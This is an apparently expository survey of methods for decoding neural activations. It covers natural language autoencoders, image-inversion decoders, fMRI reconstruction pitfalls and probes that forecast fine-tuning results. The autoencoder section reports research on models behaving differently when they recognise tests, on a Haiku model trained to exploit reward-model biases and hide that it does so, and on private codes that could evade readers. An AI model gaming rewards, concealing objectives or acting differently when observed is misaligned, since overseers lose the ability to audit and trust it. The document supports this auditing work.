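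3. The reconstructor reads $z$ but never sees $h$ or the original text. It has only the encoder's layers up to the one that produced $h$. A learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction $\hat h$.
4. The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ gives the loss, $\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

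$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructions are $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.28, 0.96)$, each has a squared error of $0.04^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.08$, so the FVE is $1 - 0.08/0.5 = 0.84$. Reconstructions of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a squared error of 0.4 each and an FVE of 0.2, although their cosine similarity to the originals is 0.8.

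Training plain copies of the encoder this way was unstable, because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation as an input embedding and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They truncated text snippets at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking" about at the cut, which in practice produced summaries of the text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

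Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8. For their open models, the researchers sampled a group of explanations for each activation and trained the verbalizer to make the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Nothing else in the training favoured readable text, and in early runs without the warm start, the explanations sometimes became garbled while the FVE rose.

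### What the reconstruction score rewards

If a verbalizer produced plausible text that did not depend on the activation, its FVE would be about 0, because the text would not help the reconstructor distinguish between activations. An FVE of 0.7 therefore shows that the explanations carry information from the activation, whereas a correct answer from an oracle does not show that the answer carries such information.

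That information may just be the input text, though. The explanations sometimes quote the text word for word. They can't reproduce all of it, because they are limited to about 500 tokens and many training texts are longer, but a good score may require little more than a description of how the text ends. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder's warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 with the full summaries.

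Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation is sufficient to identify an activation, and that an explanation can do this while describing the activation wrongly. If a verbalizer wrote "dogs" whenever the text was about cats, and the reconstructor had learned to turn "dogs" into cat activations, the reconstruction could be perfect even though every explanation was false.

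*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* comes close to testing this. It trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one from ordinary summaries and one from summaries that Claude had written to be false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the explanations' claims against the text:

| Warm start | FVE before RL | FVE after RL | Plausible claims before RL | Plausible claims after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
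| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but left the second autoencoder's claims almost entirely false. The false summaries usually still quoted the final words correctly, which may explain much of the 0.68. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could use.

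Training removes text that carries no information about the activation. In one run, every warm-start summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the sentence had disappeared from the explanations. Because it was the same for every activation, it used up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement can still be useful to the reconstructor if it varies with the activation.

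In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the two abilities separately on a released autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn candidate explanations into activations and checked which was closest to the real activation. The verbalizer's own explanation came closer than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than copies of itself with a single claim changed only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so this could be chance. The test assumed that the original explanation was true. There is no reason to expect a false original claim to come closer than its replacement, so the test probably understates how well true claims would do.

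In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) also changed 1,517 claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The method is insensitive, since a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but a crude correction for this would still leave the figure below 10%. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved the score, while masking their content words destroyed it, so the reconstruction seems to rely on the gist of the text. A probe also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist. The verbalizer therefore probably made up many details that were never in the activations.

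### Looking for a private code

The cats and dogs are an example of a private code, a convention that works only between the verbalizer and its own reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, all of which keep the meaning. These changes should have destroyed any information the verbalizer had hidden in word choice or order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Removing contradictions or condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also delete content. In Denamganaï's paraphrase test, too, rewriting an explanation had little effect. It moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting another conversation's explanation did.

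These tests can detect a code that depends on the wording of the text, but not one that depends on its meaning. If the decoder uses "dogs" to encode a cat activation, translating the text into French changes the word to "chiens", but a reconstructor that can process French can still produce the cat activation.

Dingeto found codes of this second kind in small synthetic tasks where every fact about the text was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto then scored the same explanations with a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer. Where a code had formed, the share of false statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. An independent reconstructor is therefore a better test for private codes than paraphrasing. However, these were toy models, and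 nobody has shown a code like this in a large autoencoder.

### How often the explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations for Opus 4.6 into claims and check each one against the text. According to figures quoted in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, claims about the theme were right 64% of the time, claims about named entities 28% and claims about details 24%. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. An explanation for a text about Korean history might name a historical source that the text never mentions.

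They tried two ways of finding the true claims without checking the text. The first was to delete one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the differences were too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

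The second was to run the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a text and count how often a claim came up. True claims recurred more often than false ones. But recurrence, like agreement between an oracle's samples, can't reveal a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models, although longer training might be expected to remove such claims if they contribute less to reconstruction. The rate rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, but part of the rise in their combined index came from worse writing. The results may differ because of the models or the judging. In the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the assertions. This measure is strict, since a correct description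 of what the model was about to write would presumably also count as unsupported.

Yet the same explanations were informative enough that a language model shown only an explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. This supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to read explanations for their themes rather than rely on single claims.

### Editing an explanation to change the output

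The reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so researchers can edit an explanation and test the effect on the encoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" and computed

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}),$$

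where $R$ is the reconstructor. They then added this direction to the real activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

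This shows that the reconstructor produces directions that affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a vector built from text about mice might promote "mouse" whatever the model had been planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second test to avoid this problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation. The resulting direction produced odd answers more often than a random direction did, even though the edit named no number to promote.

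They take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may simply respond to the vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then help cause the choice, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

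Even an unreliable explanation can suggest a hypothesis that researchers can check by other means. In another case from the paper, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The explanations mentioned that language long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They later found such examples.

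### Tests of evaluation awareness

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and they don't always mention recognising it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for unstated awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript of its responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model flag explanations that referred to being tested. They flagged a transcript if any of its explanations was flagged. The language model's grades agreed with those of two authors on 97% of 186 explanations.

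Nobody can observe what the model really represents about being tested, so they made three changes that should raise or lower it:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations it flagged more than 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
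- They added a vector for evaluation awareness to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations in the main test, adding it raised the rate of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Only the second change, adding a vector to the activations, comes close to separating the encoder's state from the text. Real conversations, benchmark questions and rewritten prompts all differ in their words, and the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise the benchmark on its own if it recovers enough of a question from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation, but they call that speculation. Adding the vector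 shows that the verbalizer can detect a direct change to the activations, but not that the same kind of state causes the flags in ordinary runs. Šekrst and Geld add that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes in the same way as a belief about being tested.

Even if the measure follows awareness, its values are not probabilities. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the measure flagged 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. This does not mean the model took 26% of the problems for tests, or was 26% confident that each one was a test. The figure depends largely on the rule that one flag among 50 sampled tokens is enough to flag a problem, much as the Patchscopes scores depended on having 32 attempts. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of being flagged, the method would flag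 26% of transcripts, and sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise that to 70% with no change in the model.

The rule can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model mentioned being tested more often than the autoencoder indicated awareness, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Even then, small differences may be due to chance, since a result of 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

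### The auditing experiment

In the auditing experiment, an AI agent had to discover the hidden objective of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, had 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it found that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

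Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that referred to known reward-model biases. Some explanations named the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text did not help.

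The autoencoder's training text contained none of the invented documents. But its verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the modified model, so their weights held knowledge of the study. The activation may have represented only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer may have added the connection to reward models.

This weakens the claim that the explanations revealed what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe, but not the practical result. Whether the knowledge was in an activation or in the copied weights, it came from the audited model, and an auditor can use it to look for a hidden objective. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy.

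There is also some evidence that the activations mattered. Verbalizers trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never mentioned reward models in general. If the copied weights were enough to connect chocolate to reward-model bias, these verbalizers should have done so too. The result also matches earlier work that found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the model but not in later layers.

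Two controls would test this. The first is to give the modified model's activations to an autoencoder trained on the original Haiku 3.5, which has never encountered the study. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned descendants of the model they were trained on, so this control may be feasible, although Haiku was modified more extensively. The verbalizer would be very unlikely to name the Oxford study, but it could still mention reward models. The second control is to give the original model's activations on the same chocolate recipe to the autoencoder that started from the modified copy. If its explanations still mentioned known reward-model biases, those mentions would have to come from the verbalizer's weights.

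In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the text or explanations of four to eight activations from that text. The model was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 prompt wordings, so the explanations clearly gave it information that it could not report from the text. But as with oracles, the fairer baseline would be a copy of the model with similar training that reads the text.

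### Limitations and attempted remedies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list five limitations:

- **Confabulation.** Explanations contain false claims. Readers can check those about the text, but those about the model's processing are much harder to verify.
- **No mechanistic grounding.** Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation.
- **Excessive expressivity.** The verbalizer is a full language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain.
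- **Cost.** Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each explanation takes hundreds of tokens, so covering every token becomes impractical beyond transcripts of about 10,000 tokens.
- **A degenerate objective in the limit.** With enough training, the verbalizer might copy the input text or write in a code that only the reconstructor can use.

They also warn that results depend on the layer and that some information, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, may be impossible to put into words.

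Better reconstruction does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, explanations became less informative about a book's period and about how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Adding a reward for true claims in a final 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate but reduced sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

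Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation can point left, right, up or down, and an explanation establishes only that it is horizontal. Left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the explanation doesn't improve the best single guess and earns no reward. Their Flow-NLA replaces the single guess with a model of all the activations compatible with the text, which rewards such partial information. On three open models, it kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but its reward still doesn't require any claim to be true.

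## Reconstructing images from representations

With a decoder that produces pictures, a researcher can see which parts of an image an activation encodes by generating many pictures from it and comparing them. Suppose an image encoder processes a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and the decoder generates 20 pictures from the activation. If all 20 show a dog facing left, but some show a lawn and others a beach, the activation probably encodes the dog and its direction but not the background, which the decoder filled in. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) apply this rule in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, attributing to the representation only what the samples share.

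The rule can fail in both directions. If nearly every dog in the decoder's training data wore a collar, the decoder may draw a collar every time, whatever the activation encodes. The decoder may also vary a detail that the activation encodes, because it never learned to use that part of the activation. Interpreting the samples therefore requires knowing the decoder's prior, meaning which images it would tend to produce without an activation.

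### Three kinds of decoder and their priors

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed pictures without training a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of a picture $x$ until its activation $\Phi(x)$ was close to the target activation $\Phi_0$. Apart from a scaling constant, they minimised

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + \lambda_1 R_1(x) + \lambda_2 R_2(x),$$

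where $R_1$ penalises extreme pixel values and $R_2$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This prior contains nothing about dogs or lawns, so any recognisable object in the result must come from the activation. Different starting noise gives different pictures, and the differences show what the encoder ignores. But a weak prior makes for poor pictures. One form of the smoothness penalty left spikes in the image, and another removed them but washed out the edges.

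Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network $f$ to reconstruct an image $x$ from its activation $h$ in one pass. They could recover colours and rough contours from the higher layers of an image classifier, and even from its predicted class probabilities. The training minimised the squared error $\mathbb{E}\lVert x - f(h)\rVert^2$, which is lowest when the output is the average of all the images compatible with the activation. Suppose an activation encodes a ball but not whether it is red, $(1,0,0)$, or blue, $(0,0,1)$, and both are equally likely. Always drawing it red gives an average squared error of 1. Drawing it purple, $(0.5,0,0.5)$, gives 0.5, so the network outputs a purple ball, which matches neither image.

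Their follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), attributes the overly smooth pictures to this averaging. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains that the remedy was an additional loss that favours pictures a second network classifies as real. This makes the pictures sharper but harder to interpret. The network still produces one picture per activation, and if it makes something red, the picture doesn't show that the colour was a guess.

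Bordes and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step and produces a different picture each time. In the ball example, a well-trained diffusion model would draw the ball red about half the time and blue the other half. Bordes and colleagues gave their model the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 encoder computes for a photograph. The diffusion model had learned what photographs look like from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, so its prior is much richer than a smoothness penalty.

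They applied it to encoders trained on unlabelled photographs to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph. People usually discard the last few layers, called the projector, and use the activations before it. Pictures generated from these earlier activations hardly varied, with even the animal's pose and size staying the same, while those generated from the projector's output varied much more. Consistent with this, linear probes on four encoders classified photographs 8–10 percentage points less accurately from the projector's output than from the earlier activations.

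Bordes and colleagues also altered the photograph and checked whether the samples changed too. The earlier activations still encoded the object's size, the background colours and whether the photograph was in black and white, although training had encouraged the encoders to ignore changes in these properties.

To check that the decoder was faithful, the researchers passed the generated pictures back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their activations were. For most of the encoders trained without labels, the original photograph almost always ranked first. For one trained with labels, its average rank was 5.65. This check can catch a decoder's error only if the encoder distinguishes the generated picture from the original. If the encoder ignores colour, a decoder that draws every ball red would pass, because a red ball and a blue ball have the same activation.

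### Details that survive in frozen vision encoders

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the representations of two frozen encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP had learned only to match pictures with captions. SigLIP2 had also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of pictures and match its own outputs across different views. Each decoder was a small network of four transformer blocks followed by layers that restore the resolution, trained on 115,000 photographs with squared error. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested.

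Such detailed reconstruction is possible partly because the activations are so large. At the lowest resolution, the encoder turns 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values each, into 14 × 14 vectors of 768 numbers. Both come to 150,528 numbers, so lack of space doesn't force the encoder to discard anything. A good reconstruction shows what information survived the encoder, but not that the encoder computed anything useful.

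Because the decoder used squared error, details it could not recover should mostly come out blurred rather than invented. Allakhverdov and colleagues measured the similarity between originals and reconstructions using activations from either SigLIP2 or CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions. SigLIP2 is also one of the encoders under study, so scores from an unrelated measure are more convincing.

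They also studied how the encoder represents colour. They computed activations for photographs before and after swapping red and blue, and fitted a matrix $Q$ that turns one set of activations into the other. They required $Q$ to preserve lengths and, like the colour swap, to undo itself when applied twice. Applying the same $Q$ at every position in the activation swapped red and blue in the reconstruction.

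A third experiment used a linear map from the activations of black-and-white photographs to those of the colour originals. If a banana is yellow in the reconstruction, the encoder may have learned that bananas are yellow. But the map and the decoder also learned from colour photographs, so either of them could have supplied the colour instead.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) splits the activations of an encoder such as DINOv3 into sparse features, changes only one feature and decodes the result into a picture. This is meant to separate properties that occur together, such as the presence of a pattern and its density, which are hard to tell apart by looking at photographs that activate the feature. A change in the picture still needs checking, because the decoder may add whatever usually accompanies the property.

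*Readout Representation* (2025) found that pictures could still be recovered faithfully from substantially perturbed activations in the early and middle layers of the image classifier VGG19. Adding a little noise is therefore a poor test of whether a decoder depends on an activation. The picture may stay the same because the information is redundant, even if the decoder uses the activation.

### Spurious reconstruction from brain activity

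The problem of the prior is clearest in attempts to use brain activity to reconstruct what a person is looking at. The brain takes the place of the encoder, and the activation is an fMRI scan, which measures activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. In most methods, a regression translates the scan into features that an image generator accepts, and the generator turns them into a picture.

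*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such methods, Brain-Diffuser and a method by Takagi and Nishimoto. Both use diffusion models guided by CLIP features and had produced convincing pictures on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a set of brain scans from eight people looking at thousands of photographs. But the captions of these photographs formed only about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". Most clusters appeared in both the training and test sets, and many test photographs closely resembled training photographs, even in layout.

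They then tried both methods on Deeprecon, a data set built to avoid this overlap. According to *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), it has 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs from other categories and 40 artificial test images. The reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Both methods produced realistic scenes even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method, iCNN, reconstructed images faithfully on both data sets. It adjusts a picture until its VGG19 features match those predicted from the scan, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did. Two of iCNN's developers co-wrote the critique, and the comparison used one person from each data set, so independent replication would be valuable.

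Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures per scan and showed the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test images, which should destroy all information about individual photographs, and still got plausible matches. Making several attempts raises the chance of a lucky match, as with the 32 attempts in Patchscopes, and using a generator that produces only a few familiar scenes raises it further.

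The regression was also at fault. For a new scan, ridge regression predicts the features

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i,$$

where the $y_i$ are the features of the $N$ training photographs and the weights $m_i$ depend on the scan. If the training features are all combinations of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the third number in every prediction is 0, and a photograph with the features $(0,0,1)$ is out of reach. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It would happen even with a perfect generator.

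Simulations used 500,000 training examples and varied the number of clusters they came from. With few clusters, the regression never identified examples from a new cluster, but with enough, it did as well on new clusters as on those in the training data. The number of clusters needed grew roughly linearly with the number of feature dimensions, so the training data have to cover the dimensions but not every combination of values.

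When they withheld a whole cluster of real photographs, such as skiing, the predicted features often never matched the right cluster. Yet a common score, pairwise identification, stayed above chance. It measures how often a prediction is closer to the correct picture than to another test picture. Suppose the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and the method identifies the correct picture with probability $q$ when the other picture is from a different category but only guesses when both are from the same one. The expected score is

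$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q.$$

With $q = 1$, this is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40, although the method cannot tell one giraffe from another.

Shirakawa and colleagues recommend checking the training and test sets for near-matches, withholding whole concepts from training, testing on artificial images and inspecting a wide range of results by eye. They also recommend a recovery check, which gives the generator a photograph's true features instead of those predicted from a scan. If the generator can't reconstruct the photograph from these, better brain data would not help. In this check, the two CLIP-guided methods produced images with similar content but a different appearance, while iCNN's images were close to the originals.

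### How much the scans contribute

Despite the critique, some of these pictures do depend on brain activity. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) collects results from studies in which 500 raters chose which of two reconstructions matched the picture a person had seen. The same method produced both reconstructions from different scans, so the generator's realism gave neither an advantage. Raters chose correctly 80% of the time for Brain-Diffuser and 83% for a newer method, MindEye2, where chance is 50%. Even for simple shapes, the figures were 72% and 76%. Takagi and Nishimoto's method was at chance. The scans clearly influence Brain-Diffuser's pictures, though this test doesn't show how many of the details they determine.

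*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this by compressing each scan before it reached the generator. With about 14,000 voxels reduced to 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser kept 75–100% of its score, depending on the metric. These percentages overstate how much of the scans' contribution survived compression, because the score was already high when random noise replaced the scans. For example, if the full score were 0.80, the score with noise 0.60 and the compressed score 0.76, compression would keep 95% of the score but only 80% of what the scans added. Mayo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score with noise and the score with perfect features alongside the scores at different levels of compression.

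*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) compares the regression's error with the smallest error possible for any combination of the training features. As the training set shrank from 1,200 photographs to 150, the regression's error approached this minimum, so cleaner scans could have reduced it only slightly. The paper proposes sparse regression, which predicts each feature from its own small selection of voxels. The predictions are then no longer confined to combinations of the training features.

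Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, withheld one broad category at a time, such as animals, from a person's training data. They then used object detectors to check whether the reconstructions contained the right object. The averages over four people and 12 categories were:

| Method | Right object, category in training | Right object, category withheld | Pairwise identification, in training | Pairwise identification, withheld |
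|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33% | 7% | 90% | 81% |
| MindEye2 | 44% | 10% | 96% | 89% |
| Brain-IT | 50% | 31% | 97% | 95% |

The identification scores, which were based on an image classifier's features, showed little of the loss. MindEye2 failed even though it had trained on other people's scans for the withheld category and its generator could draw animals. Kim and colleagues explain that the generator has learned how to produce images, but the method still has to learn which brain patterns correspond to animals, and it had no scans for that category from this person.

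They supplied such examples artificially, using a model that predicts a person's scan from a photograph. Training MindEye2 on predicted scans for the withheld category raised its success rate from 10% to 29%. In a test on one person, correctly paired predictions closed 64% of the gap to real scans, while the same number of predictions for other categories closed 2%. The original failure was therefore not evidence that the scans lacked information about animals. Researchers who study an artificial encoder can avoid this shortage because they can compute activations for as many photographs as they like.

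The choice of metric can also hide a failure. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study that reconstructed imagined pictures. Pairwise identification was about 75% when similarity was measured with CLIP features, but near chance when it was measured with pixels. The reconstructions had been optimised to match CLIP features predicted from the brain scans, so the high score mainly confirmed that the optimisation had worked.

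Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how far the score $E$ falls when the method receives a scan from a different picture, with the generator's random seed unchanged:

$$\tilde\Lambda = \frac{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{swapped}}}{E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Suppose the score is 0.90 and chance is 0.50. If swapping in the scan of any other picture lowers the score to 0.55, $\tilde\Lambda$ is 0.88. If swapping in the scan of another picture from the same category lowers it only to 0.85, $\tilde\Lambda$ is 0.13, and most of the score came from the category. Nobody has validated the measure on independent data, but the same swap can be applied to any encoder.

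### A procedure for image decoders

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image encoder represents the colour of a bus.

1. Withhold some categories from the pairs of activations and photographs that train the decoder, and report results on them separately. A pretrained generator will have learned about buses anyway, but it won't have learned which activations go with them.
2. Find out what the decoder can draw. If it has a separate generator, give the generator the true features of buses in several colours. A generator that turns them all red can't answer the question.
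3. Decide in advance how many pictures to generate per activation, for instance 20, and count all of them. Have raters who don't know the original record the colour, or use a classifier unrelated to the decoder's training.
4. Swap in the activation of a bus of another colour. Suppose 18 of 20 pictures are red with the activation of a red bus. If 17 are still red with that of a blue bus, red is the decoder's default. If only one is red and most are blue, the colour follows the activation.
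5. Fit a simple probe for colour on the same activations, with the controls described earlier. Include buses of every colour in every kind of street, or both the probe and the decoder may infer red from a London background.

The results can disagree in informative ways:

| Colour across samples | Colour after the swap | Simple probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Follows the new activation | Reads it | The activation encodes the colour and the decoder uses it |
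| Constant | Stays the same | At chance | The decoder supplies its default colour |
| Constant | Stays the same | Reads it | The activation encodes the colour but the decoder ignores it |
| Varies | Varies in the same way | Reads it | The decoder fills in a colour that it could have read |
| Varies | Varies in the same way | At chance | Neither method finds the colour |
| Constant | Follows the new activation | At chance | The colour is in a form that the probe can't read, or the decoder infers it from something else |

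Two further tests can help with the last case. The first is a nonlinear probe, which may find the colour. The second uses photographs edited to change only the colour of the bus, so that its surroundings no longer give clues to the colour.

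## Comparing encoders when a language model is attached

Most generative decoders are built for practical tasks rather than for studying an encoder. A medical model that writes reports from scans, for example, usually has an image encoder, a language model, and a small network, called a projector, that turns the encoder's activations into vectors the language model can take in place of words. To choose among several encoders, developers often attach each one to the same language model, fine-tune the combination, and compare the scores of the text it writes.

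Such a score depends on every part of the system. An encoder can score badly because it lacks the relevant information, but also because the projector lost it, the language model never learned to use it, or the metric doesn't measure it. An encoder can also score well without that information, because the language model has learned what reports usually contain. A simple probe on the encoder's activations avoids most of these problems and takes far less compute. But developers want good text, so the probe is only useful to them if it ranks the encoders in the same order as fine-tuning would.

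### Forecasting the result of fine-tuning

In *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on encoders for three-dimensional CT scans. They compared nine variants built from five pretrained encoders. Three of the encoders produce more activations than a language model can accept, so the researchers reduced the activations to 216 per scan in two ways, by organ and by averaging over a grid, which gave six variants. The other two encoders, ViSD and fVLM, produce only four activations per scan. The ninth variant adds one activation from CT-CLIP, one of the first three encoders, to ViSD's four.

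Liang and colleagues attached every variant to four language models and trained each combination to write reports on chest scans. They also trained two of the language models to answer multiple-choice questions about size, density, location and texture, such as how wide the heart is or how far it sits from the midline. Software computed the correct answers from the scans. The probe received the same activations as the language model and predicted the diseases or measurements directly.

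They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For nine variants without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{120},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between variant $i$'s rank by probe and its rank after fine-tuning. If the rankings match except that one variant moves three places, the three it passes each move one place, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$.

With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was 0.90 for the reports' clinical accuracy, 0.93 for size, density and texture, and 0.97 for location. The paper timed two probes, which trained in 14 and 49 seconds. Fine-tuning and evaluating a language model on the same activations took 6.6 to 14.9 GPU-hours.

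Nine points leave a lot of uncertainty, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. An approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which for $\rho = 0.90$ and $n = 9$ runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. Even this is probably too narrow, because it treats the variants as independent and several of them share an encoder. The order at the top is also close to arbitrary. The three best variants were within 0.003 of each other on clinical accuracy, while a change of inference software alone shifted that score by about 0.01.

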